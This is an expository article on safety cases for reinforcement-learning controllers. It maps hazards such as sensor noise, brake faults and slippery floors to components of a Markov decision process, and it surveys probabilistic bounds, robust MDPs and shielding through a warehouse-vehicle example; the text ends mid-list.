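# Describing threats to learned controllers as changes to parts of a Markov decision process

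## Markov decision processes, learned controllers and safety cases

A learned controller is a control policy, usually trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses a system's actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Developers often train the controller in a simulator and then use it elsewhere, where the floor may be wetter, the camera dirtier and the people less predictable. One way to keep track of what can go wrong is to describe each threat as a change to one part of the Markov decision process (MDP), the mathematical model behind the training.

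*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) proposes describing threats to a learned controller as changes to parts of a Markov decision process. Its example is an automated vehicle in a warehouse, and it includes a table of hazards. The vehicle has to reach a destination without hitting anyone, a task that is sufficient to illustrate every part of the model.

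### The model and the policy

An MDP is a model of sequential decisions with five parts, $(S, A, P, R, \mu_0)$:

- $S$ is the set of states. One state records where the vehicle is, how fast it is moving, what it carries, and where the shelves and the workers are.
- $A$ is the set of actions, for instance a speed for the left wheel and a speed for the right.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the transition probabilities: how likely each next state $s'$ is after action $a$ in state $s$. Friction, the weight of the load and the walking habits of the workers all live in $P$.
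- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step, perhaps a large positive number on delivery and a small negative one for every second that passes.
- $\mu_0$ is the starting distribution, which says where everything is likely to be when a run begins.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, presents the Markov assumption as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a worker's walking direction affects where she will be in two seconds, her position alone is not enough.

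A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability for each action. Running it produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the return of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k r_k\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

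Developers commonly stop the learning after training. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, describe the routine of training until rewards and safety are both acceptable, fixing the parameters, and then deploying. A frozen policy is one whose parameters no longer change after deployment. It can still adapt its behaviour if it has a memory of recent steps, as Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. Freezing helps the safety engineer because the deployed policy is the same one that was tested, so only its environment can differ.

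The nominal MDP is the one on which the developers trained and verified the controller. A threat is any accidental or deliberate departure from it that could cause harm.

### The control loop, with sensors and motors put back in

The textbook loop runs from state to action to next state and reward. It does not represent a camera or a brake separately, because these count as part of the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as anything the learner cannot change arbitrarily, which includes a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware. The boundary between learner and environment can still be drawn in different places. According to the chapter, a driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of where to drive.

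This freedom is harmless when designing a learning algorithm, but it makes faults harder to trace. $P$ combines the effects of a worn brake with those of the floor's friction and the staff's behaviour, and a smeared lens has no natural place in the model if the policy receives the state itself. Haider and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, assume that the policy observes the true state, and they explain when this assumption fails. As long as the quantities missing from the observation stay constant, a policy can infer them from experience, but the environment becomes only partially observable once something disturbs it. For example, the observation can omit the floor's grip if it never varied in training, but not once somebody spills oil on the floor.

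So the loop needs two extra steps. One pass through it looks like this:

1. The warehouse is in a true state $s_t$.
2. The sensors turn that state into an observation $o_t$, drawn from the observation mechanism $O(o \mid s_t)$.
3. The frozen policy takes in $o_t$ and issues a command $a_t$.
4. The motors, brakes and wiring turn the command into an executed action $u_t$, drawn from the execution step $X(u \mid a_t)$.
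5. The warehouse moves to a new true state $s_{t+1}$, drawn from $P(s' \mid s_t, u_t)$.
6. A reward $R(s_t, u_t, s_{t+1})$ follows, and the loop starts again from $s_{t+1}$.

With perfect sensors and motors, $o_t = s_t$ and $u_t = a_t$, and the textbook loop comes back. With imperfect motors, the textbook MDP still works if one folds the execution step into the transitions:

$$\bar P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_u X(u \mid a)\, P(s' \mid s, u).$$

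$\bar P$ correctly describes what follows a command, but it no longer shows whether the brake or the floor is responsible.

"Action", without further qualification, means the command $a_t$ that the policy issues. The point needs fixing because usage differs. Wibowo and colleagues break one step of the loop into five factors,

$$p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s'),$$

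and their $a$ is the action the system actually executes. Their third factor, which they call policy implementation, therefore stretches from the observation all the way to the executed action, and takes in numerical rounding and the pruning of the network as well as the hardware. The execution step $X$ is narrower: it begins only once a command exists. A network that issues different commands because an engineer has pruned it is, strictly, a different policy.

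That leaves five components, meaning parts of the MDP or of the loop around it that can change separately in the model: the starting distribution $\mu_0$, the observation mechanism $O$, the action execution $X$, the transitions $P$ and the rewards $R$. The model does not establish whether problems in real warehouses also affect one component at a time.

### Safety as a probability

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, for instance those in which the vehicle is in contact with a person, and let a run last $H$ steps. The failure probability of policy $\pi$ in the MDP $M$ is the chance of entering $U$ at any point in the run:

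$$p_{\text{fail}}(\pi, M) = \Pr\big(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H\big).$$

A safety requirement limits the probability of failure, $p_{\text{fail}} \le \delta$. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) expresses the same limit as a probability of staying safe, calling a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if the state stays inside a safe set at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this definition among the common notions of safety, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) likewise caps the collision probability of a delivery vehicle. Here $s_t$ is the true state, so a collision counts whether or not the sensors register it.

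The phrase "at any point in the run" matters because a small chance of failure at each step can add up to a large one over the whole run. Haider and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of safety for a controller: keeping an expected cost below a limit, meeting a constraint with some probability, and meeting it always. They define the second level so that it constrains each step separately. If a vehicle is safe with probability 0.999 at each step and failures are independent, it would get through only about 37% of its 1,000-step runs without a failure.

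A controller with a high expected return is not necessarily safe. The reward does not appear in the definition of $p_{\text{fail}}$, and many good runs can outweigh a few terrible ones in the expectation. Suppose policy A takes the long way round, never touches anyone and earns a return of 80 every time. Policy B cuts through the packing area, earning 100 in 95% of runs and −100 in the 5% in which it hits someone. B's expected return is 90, so training to maximise expected return selects B over A. A return below −300 for a collision would reverse the ranking, but someone has to find that number, and Chen and colleagues describe this kind of reward tuning as slow, manual and specific to each problem.

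One can squeeze a bound out of the return if the reward punishes every unsafe run. Let no run earn more than $G_{\max}$ and no unsafe run more than $G_{\text{bad}}$. Then $J \le (1-p_{\text{fail}})\,G_{\max} + p_{\text{fail}}\,G_{\text{bad}}$, which rearranges to

$$p_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{G_{\max} - J}{G_{\max} - G_{\text{bad}}}.$$

The bound is 5% for B, which is exactly right, and 10% for A, which never hits anyone. Both bounds are valid, but they make A look more dangerous than B. If the reward ignores the harm, $G_{\text{bad}}$ may equal $G_{\max}$, and then the formula gives no bound.

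The 2024 experiments by Haider and colleagues include such a case. They trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target, with a reward of −1 for every step the box was not there, then froze the policy and ran it for 100 episodes in each of several altered environments. The average return was −19.41 with a box 20 times heavier than in training, and −20.20 with a normal box that started near the edges of the table. The returns are nearly equal, and slightly better with the heavy box, but the arm dropped the heavy box dangerously (to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm) in 30 episodes, compared with 12 for the normal box.

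Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses a separate cost signal and keeps its expected total below a limit, a setting called a constrained MDP. This limits only the average cost across runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own cost limit does not guarantee that every run stays under it. Chen and colleagues add that such a limit can allow a violation in every run, as long as the violations are small enough in total.

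They also restate a special case in which a cost limit does bound the probability of leaving the safe set. The cost is the fraction of time steps spent outside the safe set, and its expected value must be at most $\delta/(T+1)$, where $T+1$ is the number of time steps in the run. A run that leaves the safe set spends at least $1/(T+1)$ of its time outside, so the probability of leaving cannot exceed $\delta$. This limit can be much stricter than the probability requirement. With 1,000 time steps and $\delta = 5\%$, a vehicle that leaves the safe set in 1% of its runs, for 100 steps each time, meets the probability requirement, but its expected cost is 20 times the limit.

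### Safety cases

A low failure probability in a model is not enough to justify letting a system drive among people. A safety case is meant to provide that justification. It is a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases began to require an argument explaining how the design, the checks and the tests combine to ensure safety. In the 1990s practitioners started to organise the argument around claims. The paper uses the wider term "assurance cases", which also covers claims about properties other than safety.

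A safety case has one claim at the top, for example that the vehicle touches a person in at most one run in 10,000. The claim specifies its context, such as the building, the shift, the maximum load and the length of the runs. Below it are one or more layers of sub-claims, supported by evidence such as test logs, proofs and inspection records. *PLACIDUS* (2024) describes the usual diagram, in goal structuring notation, as a tree whose root and internal nodes are claims and whose leaves refer to evidence, assumptions or claims that nobody has worked out yet. One of its examples relies on a mathematical check of a model, so it needs a sub-claim that the model represents the system, as does any argument that relies on an MDP.

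Evidence in a safety case has to bear on the claim above it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. If the two are about equal, the evidence has no weight. For example, a thousand runs without incident on a dry floor don't support the claim that a vehicle copes with a wet floor, because a vehicle that slides on water would have produced the same results.

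A safety case can also fail when all its evidence is good, because dividing a claim into sub-claims is sound only if the sub-claims together imply it. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) cites the standard ISO/IEC 15026 for the view that confidence in a conclusion depends on both the premises and the validity of the inference from them. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, call a case "supported" when every piece of evidence is adequate for its claim and every division is sound. In their example of a division that is always sound, one shows that event *a* always precedes event *b* by showing that *a* precedes some event *c* and that *c* precedes *b*.

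Dividing a claim over a list is harder to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby single out arguments that go through a system's components or hazards one by one. For such a step to be deductive, it needs evidence that the list is complete and that the claim distributes over its items, meaning that if it holds for each item, it holds for the whole. In their example, a test process is sound if the means of judging results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software under test is the real software. That follows only if nothing else threatens the process, and this further claim needs its own evidence, much as a hazard analysis does.

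Completeness is the more familiar worry, and distribution is easier to overlook. The warehouse vehicle shows how distribution can fail. It is travelling at 2 m/s when a worker steps out 3 m ahead and stops there. Its brakes normally slow it by 2 m/s², so it halts after 1 m. If the camera lags by 0.6 seconds, a change to $O$, it halts after 2.2 m. If the brakes instead lose half their force, a change to $X$, it halts after 2 m. Both sub-claims hold, because the vehicle stops in time with either change alone. With both changes together it needs 3.2 m, which is more than the 3 m available.

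Bloomfield and Rushby allow steps in which the premises do not fully imply the conclusion, but they want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", with the gap marked in the argument so that reviewers can find it.

If each threat is a change to one component, a developer might try to argue safety one component at a time. Write $M_i$ for the nominal MDP with only component $i$ changed, within stated limits, and suppose that good evidence shows $p_{\text{fail}}(\pi, M_i) \le \delta_i$ for every $i$. The top claim, however, is about the warehouse, where any of these changes may be present, including several at once, and perhaps nobody can tell which. Haider and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the decomposition makes it possible to isolate the concerns and treat each separately. Wibowo and colleagues warn that strong performance under one kind of change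 does not establish robustness under another. To turn the separate bounds $\delta_i$ into a bound for the whole system, the developer needs further facts about the list of threats and how they combine. The remaining questions are which facts would be enough and whether anyone can obtain them for a real controller.

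## Hazard analyses that assign each hazard to a component

The easiest way to produce a list of threats is a hazard analysis on paper, in which somebody writes down what could go wrong and marks the part of the Markov decision process that each item changes. Haider and colleagues did this for the warehouse vehicle in 2021, in a short contribution that dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* page lists among the workshop's posters.

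### The trouble with the older labels

Researchers already had many names for a gap between training and use, including domain adaptation, novelty detection, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and robust reinforcement learning. Haider and colleagues started from the objection that such approaches "struggle to provide clear boundaries" when mapped to safety-critical problems.

The poster illustrates this with a set of regions. The novelty region contains what the controller could still explore during training. The robustness region contains the novel states it has to handle, and the OOD region contains samples from a different distribution. An aisle that exists in the simulator but that the vehicle never entered during training is novel. If the owner expects deliveries there, it is also in the robustness region. A detector fitted to the training data might well flag it as OOD, although the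 simulator's distribution includes it. The labels overlap because novelty depends on what training covered, robustness on what the owner requires, and OOD on how the data compare.

In terms of the MDP, nothing about this aisle has changed, because it is in $S$ and the developers used the same $P$ and $\mu_0$. This description is clearer than the three labels, but it leaves some hazards unassigned. The vehicle may drive badly in the aisle even though no component has changed. A safety case therefore needs evidence about failures on the nominal MDP, in addition to any evidence about each threat.

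Wibowo and colleagues found similar confusion around "distributional shift". Some researchers use it for a difference between trajectories, some for a difference in which states and actions a policy visits, and others for a mismatch between an old dataset and new experience. Any of these can arise when the policy changes but the warehouse does not. Wibowo and colleagues instead count a shift only when the rule that generates the data changes. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep changing the observations without causing a shift, but a shift occurs if they start moving two cells per step.

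### Seven hazards in a warehouse

The poster's hazard table lists seven hazards that are absent during training, with a column for each of $S$, $A$, $P$, $R$ and $\mu_0$. Haider and colleagues mark one component each for a changed warehouse layout, multiple goals, an unusual starting position and noisy sensors. They mark two each for workers, other robots and vehicle malfunctions, though one of the marks for malfunctions is in brackets. From this they conclude that every hazard traces back to one or at most two components, that the mapping is "straightforward", and that developers can detect and handle the isolated issues more easily.

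Working through the rows formally makes the mapping look less straightforward. The unusual starting position is the easiest to map. If the vehicle begins a run facing the wall of a loading bay, only $\mu_0$ has changed. But if somebody picks the vehicle up halfway through a run and puts it down in another aisle, the equally unusual new position results from a transition.

The same physical change in layout can be assigned to different components, depending on what the state includes. If the state includes the positions of the shelves, a new arrangement is a new $\mu_0$. If it includes only the vehicle's position, a new arrangement changes $P$, so a command that used to move the vehicle forward may now leave it pressed against a shelf. Wibowo and colleagues follow the first convention and assign new maze and road layouts to the initial state.

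Changing $R$ does not change how a frozen policy acts, so the vehicle would keep driving to dock A even though delivery to dock B now also earns a reward. Although multiple goals seem to belong to $R$, they can therefore affect the vehicle's movements only in some other way. For instance, if the destination is one of the policy's inputs, an unfamiliar destination is part of an unfamiliar starting state.

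Workers near the vehicle are harder to assign to a single component. If the simulator contained no people, $S$ needs new variables for them, but it cannot change alone because $P$, $R$ and $\mu_0$ are all functions of the state. Once the state includes a worker's position, the analyst must also specify where she starts and how she moves. A neater approach is to make $S$ large enough from the beginning to include her position, with "absent" as a possible value. In training, $\mu_0$ makes her absent with probability 1 and $P$ keeps her absent. The threat is then a new $\mu_0$ if she is already on the floor when the run begins, or a new $P$ if she walks in later. Actions can be handled the same way, which is a good reason to leave $S$ and $A$ off the list of components that can change separately.

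Even if the simulator includes people, real people can depart from the nominal $P$, because $P$ includes the simulated people's habits. According to *how robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently*, a page from Fraunhofer IKS, the institute where Haider worked, vehicles in shared areas should stop for a person in their path, but the human remains mainly responsible for avoiding collisions. If the simulated workers always step aside, a real worker who wears headphones and doesn't hear the vehicle is a departure from $P$. The page also mentions ISO 3691-4:2020, which restricts a vehicle's top speed according to the hazards in its zone. If the site enforces this with a limiter between the policy and the wheels, the limiter itself changes the action execution $X$ unless the developers trained with it in place.

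When the hazard is another robot, the component also depends on whose perspective the model takes. If a second vehicle receives new software, $P$ changes for the first. An engineer who models both vehicles as a single system, with one joint state and one joint action, would instead attribute the change to part of the controller rather than to the warehouse. Wibowo and colleagues make the same point about systems with several learners.

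"Malfunctions" covers several causes that belong to different components. A flat tyre changes how the vehicle moves for a given wheel torque, which is $P$. A brake that delivers half the commanded force changes $X$. The 2021 table has five columns but none for $X$, so an analyst has to assign the brake fault to $P$, or argue that the set of available actions has shrunk and mark $A$. A dead camera changes none of these, at least not directly.

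The remaining hazard, noisy sensors, receives one mark in a table that has no column for sensors. The hazard fits if "state" means whatever the sensors report, because noise then makes the state itself fluctuate. But several noisy readings usually predict the next position better than the latest one does, so the readings no longer satisfy the Markov assumption. Worse, the unsafe set $U$ becomes a set of readings, so a collision that the camera misses does not count as unsafe. Including the observation mechanism $O(o \mid s)$ in the model avoids both problems, because the noise changes $O$ and the true state keeps its meaning.

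So "at most two" describes the marks Haider and colleagues made, and the number depends on how broadly each row is defined. If malfunctions are split into a worn brake, a flat tyre and a dead camera, each needs only one component. But a single row could also be a dip in the power supply that blurs the camera, weakens the brakes and reboots the vehicle in the middle of an aisle. If the reboot begins a new run, that one event changes $O$, $X$ and $\mu_0$. The poster includes no check of whether a second analyst would make the same marks, and no experiment on whether isolated hazards are in fact easier to detect. Haider and colleagues do concede that identifying a change and reacting to it is a separate problem.

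The choice of column still affects how engineers respond to a hazard. An engineer who files the worn brake under $P$ may train on floors with varied grip, while one who files it under $X$ may order a brake test every morning. Before filling in the table, the people involved have to agree on what the state contains, what the policy sees, and whether "action" means the command or its execution.

### Later schemes with separate sensors and actuators

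Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a decomposition of this kind into software. Their benchmark offers more than sixty simulated tasks, mostly in robotics and control, and lets the user insert disturbances at chosen points of the loop. They call the underlying model a Disrupted-MDP and write it as

$$(S, A, T, P, r, D_s, D_r, D_a),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in a run, $r$ is the reward function and the three $D$s are disturbances. One step goes as follows. The environment produces the true state $s_t$ and reward $r_t$. An observation-disruptor turns them into $D_s(s_t)$ and $D_r(r_t)$, which are all that the learner receives. The policy chooses an action $a_t$, and an action-disruptor replaces it with $D_a(a_t)$. An environment-disruptor determines the pair $(P, r)$ that is actually in force, which may differ from the nominal pair $(P^0, r^0)$. $D_s$ thus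 does the work of the observation mechanism $O$, and $D_a$ that of the execution step $X$.

The disruptors can act at every step, once per episode or at irregular intervals, during training or only in testing, and users can combine several. Gu and colleagues also classify disturbances by type as well as by where they occur. Random noise and adversarial disturbance can apply to all three disruptors, while internal and external shifts apply only to the environment. An internal shift might give a robot a longer torso, and an external one might add wind or a second arm that gets in the way. The 2021 table does not separate type from location. The distinction affects what test results can show, because a vehicle that copes with random errors of up to 10 cm in its position readings may still fail when an attacker picks the worst error within the same 10 cm.

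Some hazards still fit more than one component. Gu and colleagues cite malfunctions as a reason for the action-disruptor, but also list accidental malfunctions among the causes of internal shifts in the environment. They count time delays as observation disturbances, but $D_s$ takes only the current state, so representing a camera that lags by half a second requires storing the last half second of history in the state. The tuple does not include the starting distribution. Changes to it fall under the environment-disruptor, which can, for instance, move a table further from a robot arm.

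Wibowo and colleagues start from probability theory instead. They take everything that happens in one step, namely the state $s$, the observation $o$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$, and apply the chain rule, which holds for any five random variables:

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, o, a)\; p(r \mid s, o, a, s').$$

The last two factors simplify to $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ under two assumptions. The first is that the observation does not help predict the next state once the state and action are known. The second is that it does not help predict the reward once the next state is also known.

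The five factors represent, in order, the initial state, the observation mechanism, the policy implementation, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. The initial state is a separate component only at the start of a run, because every later state results from the previous transition.

The assumptions matter here. Suppose the state omits whether the floor is wet. Glare in the camera image then helps predict whether the vehicle will slide, even given the recorded state and the action, so the first assumption fails. Adding wetness to the state fixes this, but an analyst who has forgotten about wet floors will not know to add it.

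Deriving the list this way guarantees that it covers every change to the joint distribution on the left-hand side, since at least one factor on the right must also have changed. Collecting items from the literature, as Gu and colleagues did, gives no such guarantee. The assignment still depends on conventions. Wibowo and colleagues put a repainted wall under the initial state, a moving lamp under transitions and a shifted camera under observations, though all three simply make the picture look different. They also treat actions inconsistently. In their scheme, $a$ is normally the executed action, but when they classify the action noise in Robust Gymnasium, they take $a$ to be the action before the noise, which makes the noise a change in transitions. A jittery motor could therefore be classified under either policy implementation or transitions.

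The table below applies the definitions of the three schemes to the same set of changes.

| Change | Haider and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera blurs | No separate part for sensors | Observation-disruptor | Observation mechanism |
| The brake delivers half the commanded force | No separate part for execution | Action-disruptor | Policy implementation or transitions, depending on the meaning of $a$ |
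| The floor becomes slippery | $P$ | Environment-disruptor | Transition dynamics |
| The vehicle starts in an unusual place | $\mu_0$ | No separate part; nearest is the environment-disruptor | Initial-state distribution |
| The reward rule changes | $R$ | Environment-disruptor for the true reward, observation-disruptor for the reward as received | Reward mechanism |
| Time of the change | Between training and testing | Any step, episode or interval | Between training and deployment, during interaction, or both |

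### What changes, when it changes, and what people observe

The last row is the other main contribution of Wibowo and colleagues, who describe a shift by its regime as well as its component. The regime is the relation between the conditions before and after the shift. It is OOD if conditions in deployment differ from those in training, non-stationary if conditions change over time during interaction, and combined if both are true.

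A vehicle trained on dry floors and deployed in a permanently wet cold store is in the OOD regime. A vehicle that is still learning on the job when a pipe bursts is in the non-stationary regime. A vehicle with a frozen policy that trained on dry floors and drove on them all morning before a pipe burst at noon is in the combined regime, because the afternoon differs from both training and the morning. All three cases involve the same change to $P$, but a test of one does not replace tests of the others. For example, runs that start on a wet floor provide little evidence about how a vehicle behaves when it hits a puddle at full speed halfway round a bend.

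The third part of the description is what people observe: different trajectories, different visited states, a lower return or a lower success rate. Wibowo and colleagues treat these as effects, not sources. A fall in deliveries per hour could result from a change in any component that affects the vehicle's behaviour, and they leave open how to trace the symptom back to the component. Their labels are reliable only when an experimenter has made the change and knows what it was.

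### Completeness, likelihood and severity

This kind of classification helps find gaps in a body of evidence. Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven earlier studies by component and regime. Four tested changes to the initial state alone, three to transitions alone, three to both, and one to transitions and rewards. None tested the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. The selection is illustrative, and the result depends partly on the classification conventions. For example, they counted one study's change of background colours as a change to the initial state, not to the observation mechanism. Even so, the classification would show a developer planning to cite these studies in a safety case that none of them covers a failing sensor.

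The other benefit is a shared vocabulary, which gives safety engineers a way to word the context of each sub-claim. Instead of the vague "robust to distributional shift", they can write "tested with a frozen policy, on floors with as little as half the training grip, constant within each run", which specifies what the evidence covers.

Listing every component does not ensure that every hazard is listed. The factorisation guarantees a place for an oil spill under transitions, but it does not prompt anyone to think of oil. The checklist is also long. Five components have 31 non-empty combinations, which across three regimes makes 93 kinds of shift, before anyone has chosen how large a change to test. Some dangerous changes also do not show up in ordinary data. Wibowo and colleagues note that a changed component alters the joint distribution only if it affects situations that occur. For example,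 data from a week without emergency stops would not reveal a brake that fails only in emergency stops.

The marks also don't show likelihood. Suppose noisy sensors occur in one run in five and raise the chance of a collision in that run by 1 in 100,000, while brake failure occurs in one run in 10,000 and raises it by 1 in 10. Averaged over all runs, and ignoring runs with both faults, sensor noise adds 2 collisions per million runs and brake failure adds 10, but the hazard table gives a reader no reason to inspect the brakes first.

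Severity needs a further column because the failure probability $p_{\text{fail}}$ counts a brushed sleeve and a crushed foot equally if both belong to $U$, and the component that changed does not indicate which will happen. The sizes of changes are also hard to compare across columns. Gu and colleagues added random noise with the same standard deviation to observations in one experiment and to actions in another, but Wibowo and colleagues caution that the equal standard deviations need not mean equally strong disturbances. For a real vehicle, even the units differ, since position error is measured in centimetres and missing brake force in newtons.

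## Theoretical guarantees when one component changes

A hazard table records which component might change. Bounding the failure probability also requires a limit on how far that component can change and a proof that covers every MDP within that limit. Researchers have proved such results for changes to one component at a time, with the others held in their nominal form.

### The size of a change and the length of a run

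The crudest guarantee needs a single number. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. Let $P$ be the nominal transitions and $P'$ the changed ones, and suppose that for every state and action the distance between them is at most $\delta$:

$$\max_{E}\,\big|P'(E \mid s,a) - P(E \mid s,a)\big| \le \delta .$$

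Here $\delta$ measures the size of a change in one step, and no longer stands for the limit on the failure probability. Write $M$ for the nominal MDP and $M'$ for the same MDP with $P'$ in place of $P$. Over a run of $H$ steps,

$$p_{\text{fail}}(\pi, M') \le p_{\text{fail}}(\pi, M) + H\delta .$$

To see why, imagine two copies of the warehouse vehicle, one on the nominal floor and one on the changed floor.

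1. Both start in the same state and use the same random numbers to choose a command, so they issue the same command.
2. The two distributions over the next state differ by at most $\delta$. It is therefore possible to draw the two next states together so that each has its correct distribution and they coincide with probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. As long as the states coincide, the argument repeats. The chance that the copies separate at some point in $H$ steps is at most $H\delta$.
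4. If they never separate, the second vehicle fails exactly when the first does. So the second vehicle's failure probability exceeds the first's by at most the chance of separation.

The argument also works for a frozen policy with a memory, because both copies have the same history until they separate.

Suppose a run lasts $H = 200$ steps, the change is $\delta = 0.00001$ and the nominal failure probability is 0.001. The change adds at most $200 \times 0.00001 = 0.002$, so the failure probability on the changed floor is at most 0.003. Without further information, this bound can hardly be tightened. If the nominal vehicle never fails and the new floor causes an immediate collision with probability 0.00001 at each step, the failure probability is 0.001998, and the bound for that case is 0.002.

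A developer who knows where the change is can get a tighter bound. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the distance at state $s$ and action $a$. By the same argument, the bound becomes the expected sum of $\delta(s_t,a_t)$ over a nominal run, instead of $H\delta$. Suppose a puddle changes the transitions by 0.01, and the vehicle crosses it in 5% of nominal runs, for two steps each time. The extra failure probability is at most $0.05 \times 2 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. Applying 0.01 to all 200 steps would give a bound of 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

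Changing the starting distribution has a smaller effect, because the vehicle starts only once per run. If $\mu_0$ moves by a total-variation distance of $\delta_0$, the failure probability rises by at most $\delta_0$, however long the run is.

A small $\delta$ is hard to justify. Suppose the new floor differs only in causing an occasional slip. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a slip is at most 0.00001, the developer needs about 300,000 consecutive trials without one. If the change is slight but permanent, $\delta$ may not be small. Suppose the vehicle's position after a step is normally distributed around its expected value with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the new floor carries it 1 cm further at every step, $\delta \approx 0.08$, and over 200 steps the bound is far above 1. With no random variation, the old and new positions never coincide and $\delta$ is 1. The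 bound is therefore much better suited to rare disturbances, however violent, than to slight, constant ones.

### Robust MDPs and the worst-case Bellman equation

A robust MDP keeps more information about the change. For each state and action, it has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states instead of a single distribution, and the analyst looks for the worst result that any choice from these sets can produce. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, technical report 2002, journal article 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed this approach because estimated transition probabilities are never exact and the best policy can be very sensitive to them.

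The literature describes the worst case as a game against an opponent called nature. The policy issues an action, nature picks a distribution from $\mathcal P(s,a)$, and the next state comes from that distribution. Working backwards from the last step, Iyengar proves that the best guaranteed return satisfies

$$V_n(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[r_n(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s')\big].$$

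Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

A safety case usually concerns a frozen policy and a failure probability, so the maximum over actions disappears and nature maximises. Let $f_k(s)$ be the worst-case probability of entering the unsafe set $U$ within $k$ more steps. It is 1 inside $U$ and, for $k=0$, 0 everywhere else. Outside $U$,

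$$f_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \max_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, f_{k-1}(s').$$

Averaging $f_H$ over the starting distribution gives the safety case an upper bound on the probability that the frozen policy fails on any floor whose transitions stay inside the sets. If each set consists of all distributions within distance $\delta$ of the nominal one, this bound is never looser than the $H\delta$ bound. It is often much tighter, because the $H\delta$ bound counts every slip as a collision, even in an empty aisle where the vehicle is unlikely to hit anyone.

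The conference version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), describes the sets through limits on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. Its robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

### Rectangularity and its price

The backward calculation depends on rectangularity, the condition that nature's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at any other, or at a later time. Iyengar calls this a form of independence and argues that the worst-case Bellman equation is correct only if it holds, but concedes that the condition is "not always appropriate".

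Suppose the vehicle's load is unknown but fixed during a run. With a light load, it skids at a wet corner with probability 2% and has no trouble on a ramp. With a heavy load, it takes the corner safely but runs away on the ramp with probability 2%. Whatever the load, no more than 2% of runs fail. A rectangular uncertainty set, however, also includes the case where the load is light at the corner and heavy on the ramp, so the calculated failure probability is $1 - 0.98^2 = 3.96\%$. This is a valid upper bound, because the enlarged set contains both real possibilities. But it is nearly twice the true worst case, and a developer who allows a failure probability of up to 3% would reject an acceptable vehicle.

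The extra freedom that rectangularity allows is sometimes realistic. If spills appear and dry up during a shift, the grip in one aisle barely restricts the grip in the next, or in the same aisle an hour later. But rectangularity poorly describes a fixed cause that affects many states at once, such as the load, the tyre pressure or the temperature of the building.

Dropping the rectangularity condition entirely makes the problem much harder. Wiesemann and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use past observations to build a confidence region around the unknown transition probabilities, then look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. They show that for general sets of transition probabilities, even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all such problems is unlikely to exist. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity,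 allows the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state to be linked, but not those for different states. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, find that s-rectangular models are the only ones that are tractable in full generality, though other models remain tractable under narrower conditions.

In the load example, a frozen policy is easy to check. There are only two possible loads, so the developer can evaluate the policy once for each and take the larger failure probability, 2%. The hardness result matters when there are too many possibilities to check one by one. The developer can then use a rectangular set that contains them all. This quickly gives an estimate that doesn't understate the worst-case failure probability, but it also means rejecting some controllers that are good enough.

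### Shields built from learned transition probabilities

A robust MDP can also support a shield, which blocks actions that a verified model marks as too dangerous. Shields usually require known transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) removes that requirement by learning a set of possible probabilities from samples, and guarantees a limit on the failure probability under the worst-case probabilities in that set.

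Their method runs as follows:

1. For each state and action, sample the next state many times in a simulator.
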